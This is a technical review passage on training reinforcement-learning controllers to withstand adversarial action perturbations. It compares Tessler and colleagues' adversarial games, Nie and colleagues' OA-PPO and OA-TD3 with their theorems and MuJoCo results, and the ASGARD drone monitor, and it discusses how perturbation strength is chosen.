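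Step 1 is a full reinforcement learning problem in itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, removed the need to know the rewards and dynamics in advance. Their algorithm learns them while it simulates takeovers. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the number of episodes it needs for a small error e grows as

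S · A · H³ / e²

This matches the theoretical minimum for ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from logarithmic factors, so in small tasks the adversary adds little to the amount of data required. The algorithm also maintains a pessimistic estimate that, with high probability, is no higher than the policy's true worst-case return. Critic-based attacks on a walking robot cannot provide such a lower limit. However, the algorithm must count visits to each state and action, which is impossible when there are infinitely many.

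The noisy game does not separate in this way, because the executed action mixes both choices. As a result, a random policy can beat every deterministic one, which Tessler and colleagues show with a one-state game. The agent and the adversary each pick a number between -1 and 1, and the agent's reward is the square of the executed number. Let α be 0.1. If the agent always picks 1, the adversary picks -1, the environment executes 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8, and the agent receives 0.64. If the agent tosses a coin between 1 and -1, the adversary's best reply is 0. The executed number is then 0.9 or -0.9, and the agent receives 0.81 either way.

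The coin toss helps only if the adversary chooses without seeing the result. Min-Q and Min-OA-Q attackers see the action first, so they would always pull it towards zero and limit the reward to 0.64. Against such attackers, a deterministic policy does no worse than the coin toss in this example.

An iteration for the noisy game also converges, but step 2 becomes much harder because the adversary must solve a small game against an agent that may randomise, rather than find one harmful action per state. Tessler and colleagues therefore used the simpler procedure for both games in their experiments, and describe it as a heuristic in the noisy case.

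### An actor, an adversary and a joint critic

The deep version builds on DDPG, the predecessor of TD3. It trains an actor μ, which is the agent's policy, an adversary network ν, which outputs a complete action of its own, and one critic for the two of them. Both μ and ν are deterministic. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Combine the outputs of μ and ν according to the game, add exploration noise, and execute the result.
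2. Store the state, the executed action, the reward and the next state.
3. Update the critic, and change μ so that the critic's value rises.
4. After N updates of the actor, change ν once so that the critic's value falls.

The critic learns the return that follows when both networks keep acting as they do now. Its targets are:

- Probabilistic game: y = r + γ · [(1 - α) · Q(s′, μ(s′)) + α · Q(s′, ν(s′))]
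- Noisy game: y = r + γ · Q(s′, (1 - α) · μ(s′) + α · ν(s′))

The noisy target is similar to the adversary-aware critic's target, but it uses the output of ν instead of searching for the most harmful perturbation. If ν has not yet learned to output the most harmful action, the target is too high.

In the probabilistic game, the actor's update is the ordinary DDPG update multiplied by 1 - α. The adversary affects this update only through the critic's values and the states the robot visits. In the noisy game, the actor's update uses the critic's gradient at the mixed action, so the adversary's current choice affects it directly.

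Tessler and colleagues chose their settings by sweeping over α and the other options on Hopper alone, with five training runs per setting. They used α = 0.1 for both games, with 10 actor updates per adversary update in the probabilistic game and 1 in the noisy game. The probabilistic game responded fairly predictably to changes in the settings, but slight changes could radically alter the results in the noisy game, which made its settings harder to choose.

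### Results under changed mass and random noise

The 2019 experiments changed the robot's mass and, in some tests, replaced the chosen action with a random one at a given probability. These random actions could change the action far more than a Random perturbation, because they were not limited to a small box around the policy's choice. The baseline was DDPG, which explored by randomly changing the policy's weights. Tessler and colleagues published the results as graphs, without a table of scores.

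In most of the MuJoCo tasks, both games produced policies that tolerated the disturbances better than the baseline and also earned higher returns without them. The probabilistic game did better than the noisy one on Hopper, but not in every task.

Exploration may partly explain the higher nominal performance. On Hopper, training with the probabilistic game outperformed the baseline even without added exploration noise, so the adversary's takeovers gave the agent enough variety. To test this further, Tessler and colleagues let the actor gather experience without the adversary, while the updates still assumed one. The noisy game kept most of its advantage, so its gain came mainly from the training objective. The advantage disappeared for the probabilistic game, which therefore needed both the objective and the experience of being interrupted.

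The clearest failure was on InvertedPendulum, where the probabilistic game did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings, which came from Hopper, may not suit a different task, or that the adversary may have been too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole at all.

Tessler and colleagues also reversed the update ratio, so that the adversary received more updates than the actor. Performance fell, although in theory the order of the two sides makes no difference in the probabilistic game. This suggests that a strong adversary can harm training. However, the total number of steps stayed the same, so the actor also received fewer updates, which alone could explain the drop.

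Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, describe another way for training to fail. They consider a game in which the agent controls x, the adversary controls z, and the agent's return is

x²z² - xz

At x = 1 and z = 0.5, the return is -0.25 and its slopes in x and z are both zero, so gradient training stops. The agent could guarantee a return of 0 by choosing x = 0, but small steps from this point do not lead there. The proposed remedy is to add random noise to every update of both networks, which lets training escape from such points.

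They tested the noisy updates in the noisy game with α = 0.1. The updates outperformed the usual gradient methods on several MuJoCo tasks and succeeded on the inverted pendulum. They also worked without an adversary. Policies trained this way for ordinary return did as well as or better than policies that standard gradient methods had trained for the robust objective. Better optimisation alone may therefore provide some of the gains from adversarial training.

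*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) raises a similar doubt. Maximum-entropy training rewards the agent for varying its actions as well as for doing the task, without using an adversary network. On the 2019 changed-mass tests, with five random seeds, training with a large reward for variety gave results at least competitive with both games. So those tests don't show that a learned adversary is necessary, even for the kind of robustness that Tessler and colleagues measured.

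### The 2025 comparison with TD3

Nie and colleagues trained policies with both games and attacked them the same way as the others. The table gives the better of the two games' scores in each condition, with the difference from ordinary TD3 in brackets.

| Task | Nominal | Random | Biggest | Min-Q | Min-OA-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 705 (-4843) | 439 (-5008) | 411 (-4245) | 184 (-3251) | 56 (-663) |
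| Walker2d | 2616 (-1337) | 2571 (-1354) | 2467 (-1114) | 2389 (+451) | 1070 (+330) |
| Hopper | 2865 (-290) | 2830 (+685) | 2791 (+657) | 2381 (+1271) | 806 (+185) |
| HalfCheetah | 1461 (-8284) | 1390 (-7595) | 1357 (-6304) | 1323 (-4661) | 676 (-2265) |

On Ant and HalfCheetah, the policies scored poorly even without disturbances, so they had little return to lose. Ant normally earns a point for each step in which it stays upright, so a robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would have beaten the policy's nominal score of 705. On HalfCheetah, the policy kept 91 percent of its return under Min-Q and TD3 kept 61 percent, but TD3 still scored more than four times as much.

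On Hopper, by contrast, the nominal return after adversarial training was only slightly lower than TD3's, and the return under Min-Q was more than twice as high (2381 against 1110), a difference of over five times the combined margin of error. Training with random noise had brought almost no gain under the same attack.

On Walker2d, the adversarially trained policies had a nominal return one third lower than TD3's. Under Min-Q they scored 451 points higher than TD3, but this difference was smaller than the combined margin of error. Min-Q reduced their own nominal return by only 9 percent, while Min-OA-Q reduced it by 59 percent, and by 72 percent on Hopper. Training against a learned adversary protected these policies well against attacks that treat each step separately, but much less against an attack planned across steps.

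Nie and colleagues say that policies often lose much of their nominal performance when they train alongside an attacker. Their table supports this claim for three of the four tasks. The claim is harder to reconcile with the 2019 results, where nominal performance usually improved.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The games were compared with DDPG in 2019 and with TD3 in 2025. TD3 scored much higher than DDPG in experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues. On Ant, DDPG reached about 1,000 and TD3 more than 4,000. On HalfCheetah, the original form of DDPG reached about 3,300 and TD3 more than 9,000.

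Nie and colleagues do not say whether they built the two games on DDPG or TD3. If they kept DDPG, the base algorithm could explain most of the gap on Ant. But the HalfCheetah score is less than half of ordinary DDPG's, so something else must have gone wrong in that task.

The settings are a likely cause. Nie and colleagues used the values recommended in 2019, which Tessler and colleagues had chosen on Hopper, the only task where the games did well in 2025. Nie and colleagues tuned the perturbation strength and another important setting of their own method for each task. Reporting the better of the two games partly offsets this disadvantage, but it can't help if α = 0.1 is too strong for both.

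An unsuitable α would harm learning most early in training. A robot that cannot yet walk is unlikely to learn if the adversary keeps knocking it over, and it may settle for a posture that is hard to disturb but earns few points. The scores on Ant and HalfCheetah fit this pattern, but the evidence is indirect because Nie and colleagues did not publish the adversary's effect throughout training.

The losses under Min-Q and Min-OA-Q could not have been predicted from the 2019 results, because Tessler and colleagues tested finished policies with different masses and random actions, but never with a new adversary. The policies had also trained against a different kind of interference. In the probabilistic game, the adversary can replace an action entirely but acts on only one step in ten, whereas a Min-OA-Q attacker on Hopper acts at every step but can change each torque by at most 0.2.

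*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) compares training against a single adversary with training against a group of them, and shows that the ranking of methods can depend on the test. Policies trained against one adversary were relatively robust to random action noise, but those trained against the group held up better against a new adversary, trained separately for each finished policy with 10 random seeds.

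The nominal scores were measured without an attack, so the choice of attack cannot explain why they are low. Running both games on TD3, with settings chosen for each task, would show how much of the drop in score comes from training against an adversary. Until someone does this, the 2025 table is good evidence that the published settings transfer badly, but weaker evidence against the approach itself.

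### ASGARD, a drone controller with a monitor

*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) protects a simulated four-rotor drone without a learned adversary. The drone's policy outputs four commands: pitch, roll, thrust and a gain that scales its overall speed. An attacker who has broken into the software adds a bias to one or more of these commands after the policy computes them.

Salehi and Pattabiraman trained the controller on a mix of undisturbed steps and steps with such biases. During the first phase of training, an encoder network took the drone's state and information about the attack, such as which command it affected and by how much, and produced a short summary for the policy. A small network called a monitor learned to restore the original command from the summary, the corrupted command and a prediction of the drone's next state.

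A real drone would not have information about the attack, so in the second phase a new encoder learned to produce the same summary from the last 80 steps of flight, and a new monitor learned to copy the original. In flight, the monitor processes every command from the policy before it reaches the motors. In the two games, by contrast, the policy has to cope with whatever action the environment executes.

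The main comparison was with ARMOR, an earlier controller designed to withstand false sensor readings. It uses a similar two-phase training method but has no monitor. The table also includes an ordinary reinforcement learning controller. A mission succeeded if the drone came within 5 metres of its target without crashing or running out of time.

| Test | Ordinary controller | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
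| Attack on one command, average of four tests | 41% | 50% | 95% |
| Attack on all four commands | 0% | 0% | 67% |

ASGARD had no crashes in the tests with one corrupted command, and crashed in 10 percent of missions when the attack affected all four. It also completed more missions than ARMOR under attacks on commands that had not been attacked during training. After training only with pitch attacks, ASGARD completed 77 percent of missions under attacks on the other three commands, compared with 49 percent for ARMOR. After training only with gain attacks, ASGARD completed 74 percent and ARMOR 31 percent, although ASGARD completed only 44 percent when the attack was on pitch. Under roll attacks that grew gradually, ASGARD completed every mission and ARMOR crashed in every one.

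We can learn little from these results about how well the policy itself tolerates a perturbed action. The monitor receives the same summary from which the policy computes its command, so it could in principle recompute the correct command and ignore the corrupted one. That helps against an attacker who changes commands before they reach the monitor, but not when a worn motor delivers the wrong thrust, because that error arises after the monitor.

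The attacks were also easier to resist than worst-case attacks would be. Salehi and Pattabiraman set the biases within fixed ranges and did not search for the most harmful ones the way Min-OA-Q does. They cite the work of Tessler and colleagues but did not test either of the games from that work, so the drone experiments do not show whether a monitor works better than training against a learned adversary.

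## Training with an adversary-aware critic

The critic used in the Min-OA-Q attack can also be used to train a policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the critic's estimate of the worst-case return, without a second network to produce the perturbations. Nie and colleagues built two methods this way, OA-PPO and OA-TD3. Both train the policy on a mix of ordinary and adversary-aware value estimates, and a weight ω sets the share of the ordinary ones.

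### From WocaR-RL to OA-PPO

The forerunner of this approach is WocaR-RL, which Liang and colleagues designed to defend against attackers who falsify observations. Its worst-case critic learns from experience the agent has already collected, and the policy update favours actions to which this critic assigns high values. A third component penalises the policy for responding differently to similar observations. The penalty is larger in states where the choice of action matters more, as measured by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. In the video game Pong, the gap is large when the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

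On Walker2d, WocaR-RL earned 20 percent more reward under the strongest attack than PA-ATLA, which trains alongside the two-part adversary of Sun and colleagues. WocaR-RL also needed about half the experience and running time. Its walker lowered its body, while the PA-ATLA walker hopped on one leg, and Liang and colleagues suspect that the hopping policy had overfitted to its particular attacker.

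OA-PPO keeps the worst-case critic and the policy update. It has no need for the penalty, because the policy sees the true state when an attacker changes only its actions. As in PPO-Min-Q, each action's score is a weighted sum of its advantage and its value under attack, but the adversary-aware critic now supplies that value:

Ã(s, a) = ω · A(s, a) + (1 - ω) · Q_adv(s, a + δ*)

Here δ* minimises Q_adv. The PPO version of WocaR-RL instead adds the worst-case value of the chosen action itself, which assumes that the attack starts one step later.

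A one-step task shows what ω does. A robot picks a torque and earns 100 times the executed torque, but if that torque exceeds 0.6, it falls and earns nothing. An attack can change the torque by up to ε = 0.2. Without perturbations, the best torque is 0.6, which earns 60, but any upward push then makes the robot fall. The torque with the best worst-case reward is 0.4, which earns 40 undisturbed and at least 20 under attack. The weighted score is 60ω for a torque of 0.6 and 40ω + 20(1 - ω) for 0.4. The two scores are equal at ω = 0.5, so the policy chooses 0.4 below that weight and 0.6 above it.

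The two terms in OA-PPO have different scales, so an ω of 0.5 may not give them equal influence. Advantages are usually small and often negative, whereas Q_adv is a whole return, which can be in the hundreds for a walker. Adding a constant to every score in a state does not change the average gradient at the start of an update, but it makes the gradient noisier. Many PPO programs rescale the scores in each batch to an average of zero, which would remove part of the problem, but the published formula omits this step.

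### One update of OA-TD3

OA-TD3 trains three critics: the usual pair from TD3, Q₁ and Q₂, and a single adversary-aware critic. Each update works as follows:

1. Execute the policy's action plus exploration noise, and store the result.
2. Draw a batch of 256 stored steps, and compute the policy's action at each next state, with TD3's smoothing noise.
3. Move Q₁ and Q₂ towards the ordinary target, which uses the lower of their two estimates.
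4. Search for the most harmful perturbation of each next action, and move Q_adv towards the target that includes it.
5. At every second update, search for the most harmful perturbation δ* of the policy's current action μ(s), and change the policy's weights to increase ω · Q₁(s, μ(s)) + (1 - ω) · Q_adv(s, μ(s) + δ*).
6. Move the slow copies of all the networks a little towards the current ones.

Step 5 treats δ* as fixed while the policy changes. This is accurate for a small policy change if δ* is the minimum. If the search missed the minimum, the update improves the policy's value at the wrong disturbance and may not improve the worst case.

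The agent never executes δ* during training, so the training critic has little data near the corners of the box, and the policy is rarely trained to recover from a harmful perturbation.

It was an open question whether this kind of training would work with both stored experience and continuous actions. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* pointed out in 2024 that Liang and colleagues had shown WocaR-RL with stored experience only for fixed lists of actions. The combination tested in that paper collapsed under larger attacks on observations. OA-TD3 learned successfully, perhaps because action perturbations keep the attacked action inside a small, known box.

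### Projecting conflicting gradients

The two terms in step 5 may call for opposite changes. The ordinary critic might favour a longer stride, for example, while the adversary-aware critic favours a shorter, steadier one. OA-TD3 computes a separate gradient for each term and checks their dot product. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and the algorithm removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

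proj(g₁ → g₂) = g₁ - (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) · g₂

Suppose the policy has only two weights, the ordinary gradient is (4, 0), the adversary-aware gradient is (-1, 1), and ω is 0.5.

1. The dot product is 4 × (-1) + 0 × 1 = -4, so the gradients conflict.
2. The ordinary gradient becomes (4, 0) + 2 × (-1, 1) = (2, 2).
3. The adversary-aware gradient becomes (-1, 1) + 0.25 × (4, 0) = (0, 1).
4. Their weighted sum is (1, 1.5).

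Without projection, the weighted sum would be (1.5, 0.5). For a small step of size η, multiplying each update by the original gradients gives the expected change in each value:

| Update | Change in ordinary value | Change in adversary-aware value |
|---|---|---|
| Without projection, (1.5, 0.5) | +6η | -1η |
| With projection, (1, 1.5) | +4η | +0.5η |

The plain sum improves nominal performance but reduces robustness, while the projected update improves both. With a small enough step, the projected update does this for any two conflicting gradients that are not exactly opposite. If they are exactly opposite, both projections are zero and the policy stops changing. In practice the guarantee is only approximate, because Nie and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the change to each weight separately.

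Nie and colleagues say that OA-PPO does not need the projection because such conflicts arise only in methods like TD3. But OA-PPO's two scores can still favour different actions, and adding them before computing a gradient hides this conflict without resolving it.

### What the theorems guarantee

Nie and colleagues prove two theorems about an idealised version of the method. This version alternates between computing the exact Q_adv of the current policy and picking the policy whose value under the most harmful perturbation is highest in every state.

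By the improvement theorem, the new policy's worst-case return is at least as high as the old one's in every state. To see why, suppose the robot follows the new policy for one step and the old policy afterwards, under attack throughout. The new policy is chosen so that this return is no lower than the old policy's worst case. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The old policy's contribution shrinks by a factor of γ with each step, so in the limit only the new policy's worst-case return remains.

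The second theorem states that repeated rounds converge to the optimal policy, but its published proof contains an error. Once the policy stops changing, the proof correctly sets a state's value to

max over a, min over δ, of Q_adv(s, a + δ)

In the next equation, the minimum comes first, so the agent chooses its action after seeing the perturbation, which can be a large advantage. Suppose the reward is the square of the executed action, the agent picks a between -1 and 1, and ε is 0.2. If the agent picks first, its best choice is 1, the attacker reduces it to 0.8, and the reward is 0.64. If the attacker picks first, any push helps the agent, so the attacker does nothing and the reward is 1.

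Keeping the maximum first fixes the proof for deterministic policies. The contraction argument used for Q_adv then shows that the corrected equation has a unique solution and that each round shrinks the largest distance to that solution to at most γ times its previous value. For random policies, the maximum must be taken over probability distributions. Such policies may do better against an attacker who cannot see the sampled action.

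The evaluation step is better supported because it follows a standard pattern. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves that a similar operator, which takes the minimum over possible transition probabilities instead of action perturbations, also has a unique fixed point.

Both theorems assume that the policy maximises only the worst-case value (ω = 0), so neither covers the weighted objective that OA-PPO and OA-TD3 use. In the torque example, a robot that starts at the safe torque of 0.4 has a worst-case reward of 20. An exact update with ω = 0.6 would raise the torque to 0.6, where the worst-case reward is 0. The deep versions also approximate the exact values with neural networks, use a short gradient search instead of finding the exact minimum, and make small changes to shared weights instead of finding the best policy in every state.

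### Results under the four attacks

The next table gives every score for the two methods, with the difference from ordinary PPO or TD3 in brackets.

| Method and task | Nominal | Random | Biggest | Min-Q | Min-OA-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OA-PPO, Ant | 3135 (+171) | 2588 (+159) | 1961 (+85) | 890 (+350) | 523 (+637) |
| OA-PPO, Walker2d | 4705 (+381) | 4650 (+367) | 4538 (+546) | 3291 (+780) | 1936 (+617) |
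| OA-PPO, Hopper | 3413 (+233) | 3379 (+463) | 3244 (+531) | 2967 (+1416) | 2575 (+1102) |
| OA-TD3, Ant | 6228 (+680) | 5793 (+346) | 5201 (+545) | 4928 (+1493) | 2853 (+2134) |
| OA-TD3, Walker2d | 4725 (+772) | 4713 (+788) | 4637 (+1056) | 4006 (+2068) | 1172 (+432) |
| OA-TD3, Hopper | 3618 (+463) | 3433 (+1288) | 3174 (+1040) | 2554 (+1444) | 914 (+293) |
| OA-TD3, HalfCheetah | 12088 (+2343) | 11036 (+2051) | 9519 (+1858) | 7786 (+1802) | 3228 (+287) |

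The new methods have the highest average in all 35 cells, ahead of the noise-trained policies, PPO-Min-Q and the two games of Tessler and colleagues. The five scores in each row come from the same policies and tend to rise and fall together, so the 35 cells amount to seven independent comparisons.

The evidence is strongest for Min-Q. OA-TD3's gain over ordinary TD3 is at least 2.7 times the combined margin of error on every task. Under Min-OA-Q, the lead over the best competing method is much less certain:

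| Method and task | Score | Best competing score | Lead | Lead relative to combined margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OA-PPO, Ant | 523 | 58 | 465 | 1.6 |
| OA-PPO, Walker2d | 1936 | 1415 | 521 | 1.0 |
| OA-PPO, Hopper | 2575 | 1852 | 723 | 3.3 |
| OA-TD3, Ant | 2853 | 2130 | 723 | 1.2 |
| OA-TD3, Walker2d | 1172 | 1070 | 102 | 0.3 |
| OA-TD3, Hopper | 914 | 806 | 108 | 0.5 |
| OA-TD3, HalfCheetah | 3228 | 2941 | 287 | 0.5 |

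OA-PPO's 37 percent lead on Walker2d, which Nie and colleagues highlight, is no larger than its margin of error. Only the lead on Hopper is clearly more than chance. Three of OA-TD3's four leads are well within their margins of error.

OA-TD3 helps less against Min-OA-Q than against Min-Q on three of four tasks, which is surprising because it trains on the same kind of critic that Min-OA-Q uses. This may be because the attacker's critic learns from steps under attack, so it may detect harmful sequences that the training critic misses.

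On HalfCheetah, OA-TD3 scored higher than ordinary TD3 under Min-OA-Q mainly because its robot was faster to begin with. OA-TD3 kept 27 percent of its nominal return, slightly less than the 30 percent that TD3 kept. On Ant, OA-TD3 kept 46 percent and TD3 only 13 percent.

Nominal performance rose in every task, and Nie and colleagues conclude that robustness and efficient learning can go together. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, however, reports that the two goals conflict in practical policy-gradient training, even though they are consistent in theory. It also reports that standard training tends to settle on policies that perform well but are vulnerable.

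OA-TD3's higher nominal scores mean that ordinary TD3 did not find an optimal policy, since no policy can have a higher nominal return than the optimal one. Longer or better-tuned ordinary training might match OA-TD3's scores. The extra critic could also help for reasons unrelated to attacks. Running OA-TD3 with ε = 0 would test this, because Q_adv would then be another ordinary critic.

Comparing OA-PPO with the PPO-Min-Q baseline provides a similar test for PPO. OA-PPO scored higher under every condition, for example by 790 points under Min-Q on Walker2d and by 723 under Min-OA-Q on Hopper. This supports using an adversary-aware critic, provided that the baseline's code does not contain the error in its published formula.

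### OA-TD3 without projection

Nie and colleagues also trained OA-TD3 with the plain weighted sum of gradients. The brackets again show the difference from ordinary TD3.

| Task | Nominal | Random | Biggest | Min-Q | Min-OA-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5587 (+39) | 5258 (-189) | 4925 (+269) | 4565 (+1130) | 2127 (+1408) |
| Walker2d | 4227 (+274) | 4224 (+299) | 4184 (+603) | 3940 (+2002) | 1068 (+328) |
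| Hopper | 3073 (-82) | 3050 (+905) | 2467 (+333) | 1025 (-85) | 812 (+191) |
| HalfCheetah | 10458 (+713) | 9575 (+590) | 8181 (+520) | 6436 (+452) | 2954 (+13) |

The adversary-aware critic alone produced most of the gain against Min-Q on Ant and Walker2d. On Hopper it produced none, and adding the projection raised the return from 1025 to 2554. On HalfCheetah, about 70 percent of the improvement in nominal performance depended on the projection. Nie and colleagues do not report how often the gradients conflicted, so it is unclear whether the projection mattered more on Hopper and HalfCheetah because conflicts were more frequent there.

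### Choosing the weight ω

Nie and colleagues tested how much the weight ω matters by training OA-TD3 with several values of it on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They plotted each score as a ratio to ordinary TD3's score under the same attack. Values between about 0.4 and 0.6 worked best, with 0.6 doing better against weak disturbances such as Random and Biggest, and 0.4 against strong ones such as Min-OA-Q.

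This trade-off matches the torque example, although the change is more gradual because a walking robot passes through many states. The best weight depends on which disturbances the robot will face. For their main results, Nie and colleagues chose ω separately for each task, between 0.4 and 0.6.

An explicit weight at least makes the balance between nominal performance and robustness visible. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) describes an alternative method for cases where the commanded actions are scaled by a constant factor throughout an episode, as when a worn motor always delivers 80 percent of the torque. In that method the balance is only implicit and may depend on the task, which the paper lists as a limitation.

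### Training time

The adversary-aware methods take two to three times as long as ordinary training for the same number of steps. The last column gives the time they needed to reach the nominal performance of ordinary PPO or TD3.

| Algorithm and task | Ordinary training | Adversary-aware, same steps | Adversary-aware, same nominal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Walker2d | 1.60 hours | 3.05 hours | 1.48 hours (978,000 steps) |
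| PPO, Ant | 1.75 hours | 3.20 hours | 2.35 hours (1.48 million steps) |
| TD3, Walker2d | 1.87 hours | 5.41 hours | 2.70 hours (501,000 steps) |
| TD3, Hopper | 2.10 hours | 5.48 hours | 2.31 hours (425,000 steps) |
| TD3, HalfCheetah | 2.10 hours | 5.52 hours | 2.35 hours (429,000 steps) |

The search for δ* takes most of the extra time. With 20 search steps, OA-TD3 computes 20 additional gradients for every critic update and another 20 for every policy update. The policy is updated only once for every two critic updates, so the average is 30 additional gradients per critic update.

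The modest training times in the last column refer only to nominal performance. Nie and colleagues did not attack the policies at that earlier point, so the time needed to make a policy robust is unknown.

Training without a learned adversary needs less experience but does not always take less time. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* reports that on HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL, which trains no adversary, took 2.1 times as long as ordinary PPO. Of the methods that do train one, the simpler ATLA also took 2.1 times as long as PPO, and PA-ATLA took 3.9 times as long.

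### A path away from the walls

A simple maze task illustrates what the method changes. A ball starts in the lower left corner and has to reach a goal. The policy takes the ball's position and velocity as input and sets the force along each axis. It receives a reward of 200 when the ball comes within half a metre of the goal.

TD3 steered the ball close to the walls, which kept its path short, but a slightly wrong force could push it into one. OA-TD3 took a path farther from the walls, so small errors would matter less. Lee and Yoon saw the same contrast between ordinary PPO and their smoother training method. The maze example illustrates the idea, but Nie and colleagues show only one path for each algorithm and give no scores under attack, so they don't measure the benefit there.

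### Independent evidence and rival methods

All the results for OA-PPO and OA-TD3 come from one group's simulations, and no other group appears to have replicated them. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), for example, compares its method, RACER, with five others but not with OA-TD3.

The tuning also favoured the new methods, which could train at strengths of up to 0.3. The limit for the noise baseline was 0.20, and the two games of Tessler and colleagues used their 2019 settings. A fairer comparison would try the same number of settings for every method and choose among them using attacks that are not in the final test.

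Min-OA-Q is similar to the signal used in training, so it is a less independent test than it seems. Even if each attack uses a new critic, training could shape the policy so that this type of critic, or its gradient search, misses the remaining weaknesses.

RACER's results point to one possible weakness in such critics. During training against an adversary, the two critics in a pair can give very different estimates for the same action, and using the lower one then makes the target too pessimistic. RACER adds a penalty on the squared difference between the estimates. OA-TD3 has only one adversary-aware critic, so it has no such difference to measure or correct.

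In tests against newly trained adversaries, RACER scored 300 on a walking task, compared with 258 for the original adversarial method of Pinto and colleagues. Each score had a standard deviation of about 50 across five training runs, so this lead is uncertain too.

WocaR-RL did poorly in a more demanding independent test. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* describes a new implementation and an evaluation with 2,328 learned attackers per policy, compared with the 30 to 200 typical of earlier work. The attackers falsified observations. WocaR-RL's lowest return was -89 on HalfCheetah, 596 on Hopper and 185 on Walker2d, compared with 5666, 3317 and 6403 without an attack. On each task, its lowest return was the worst among the six robust training methods.

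The researchers tested the methods without the smoothing penalty that several of those methods had shared, which may have removed one of WocaR-RL's three components. However, Liang and colleagues had reported that WocaR-RL outperformed methods with learned adversaries on Hopper even without this penalty, so its absence may not explain the whole collapse. The researchers who ran these tests were also promoting a competing method.

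The same evaluation shows that testing a defence against a few attackers is not enough. The researchers trained one type of attacker with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences, and the most damaging combinations for one defence were rarely the most damaging for another. Min-OA-Q also depends on a trained critic with its own learning rate and other settings, so retuning that critic for each OA-PPO and OA-TD3 policy could lower the scores and might reverse the uncertain leads on Walker2d.

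## Setting a fixed perturbation strength

Every score under attack depends on the perturbation strength ε. If actions range from -1 to 1, an ε of 0.2 is a tenth of the full range. For a motor that can deliver up to 50 newton-metres in either direction, a perturbation of this strength can change the torque by up to 10 newton-metres.

The limit ε is the same for strong and weak commands, so perturbations can distort weak ones more. At ε = 0.2, a full-power command of 1 falls to 0.8 at worst, and the joint still turns the right way. A gentle command of 0.1 can become -0.1, which turns the joint the wrong way.

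ε also limits how much torque a policy can count on. A policy that commands 1 gets at least 1 - ε. If the walker needs a torque of 0.7 to catch itself after a stumble, no policy can guarantee a recovery once ε exceeds 0.3. At ε = 1, the attacker can cancel any command. A low return at a large ε may therefore mean that the task has become impossible, not that the policy is bad. Schott and colleagues illustrate this with a narrow bridge. If there is another route, a robust agent should learn to take it, but if the agent has to cross, the perturbations must be weak enough for it to recover.

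### The values used in 2025

Nie and colleagues list the following strengths. The last column gives the length of the perturbation, ε√n, when all n components have size ε.

| Task | Components of the action | ε | Largest combined perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Hopper | 3 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| BipedalWalker | 4 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
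| LunarLander | 2 | 0.3 | 0.42 |

The lander's ε is twice Ant's, but the largest combined perturbation is the same, which may be a coincidence, because the lander has only two commands to disturb. Nie and colleagues tuned the training strength between 0.1 and 0.3 for each task rather than deriving it from a measured disturbance. Their results therefore compare policies at strengths that suited the experiments, and a real motor's errors could be much smaller or larger.

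The effect of a given ε also depends on how often the policy acts. The walker's policy issues a command every 0.008 seconds, so an attacker can change the perturbation's direction 125 times a second. A controller that issues 50 commands a second holds each one for 0.02 seconds, so a single perturbation of the same torque lasts two and a half times as long and changes the joint's motion more.

### Converting from other scales

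In the noisy game of Tessler and colleagues, the executed action is (1 - α) · a + α · b, where b is the adversary's choice. Subtracting the agent's action a gives the perturbation:

δ = α · (b - a)

Since b lies between -1 and 1, the largest possible shift is α · (1 + |a|). With α = 0.1, this is between 0.1 and 0.2:

| Intended torque | Possible executed torque | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
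| 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.2 |

The noisy game therefore never allows a perturbation larger than ε = 2α, and it often allows only smaller ones. At ε = 0.2, an attacker can raise a torque from 0.5 to 0.7, while the adversary in the noisy game, with α = 0.1, can raise it only to 0.55. If the motor clips its commands, this difference disappears at full power, where both can only reduce the torque, by at most 0.2. For policies that mostly use extreme commands, like those Seyde and colleagues recorded, α = 0.1 therefore has nearly the same effect as ε = 0.2.

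This conversion helps interpret the poor HalfCheetah result for the two games in 2025. The noisy game at α = 0.1 never changed a torque by more than 0.2, the strength listed for that task. Yet without an attack, OA-TD3 earned about eight times as much reward as the better of the two games, so the size of the perturbations alone can't explain the gap. The robot in the noisy game also had to execute the perturbations while it was still learning, which the OA-TD3 robot did not.

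The probabilistic game has no equivalent ε, because the adversary replaces the whole action but only on some steps. Its average executed action is the same as in the noisy game, (1 - α) · a + α · b, so both games do the same damage if Q is linear in the action. They differ when Q curves downward. For a single torque with curvature H, the average change from curvature is:

- Noisy game: ½ · H · α² · (b - a)²
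- Probabilistic game: ½ · H · α · (b - a)²

With α = 0.1, occasional replacement does ten times as much damage through curvature as constant interference. The factor of ten is only a rough estimate, because replacing a whole action is too large a change for the quadratic approximation to be accurate.

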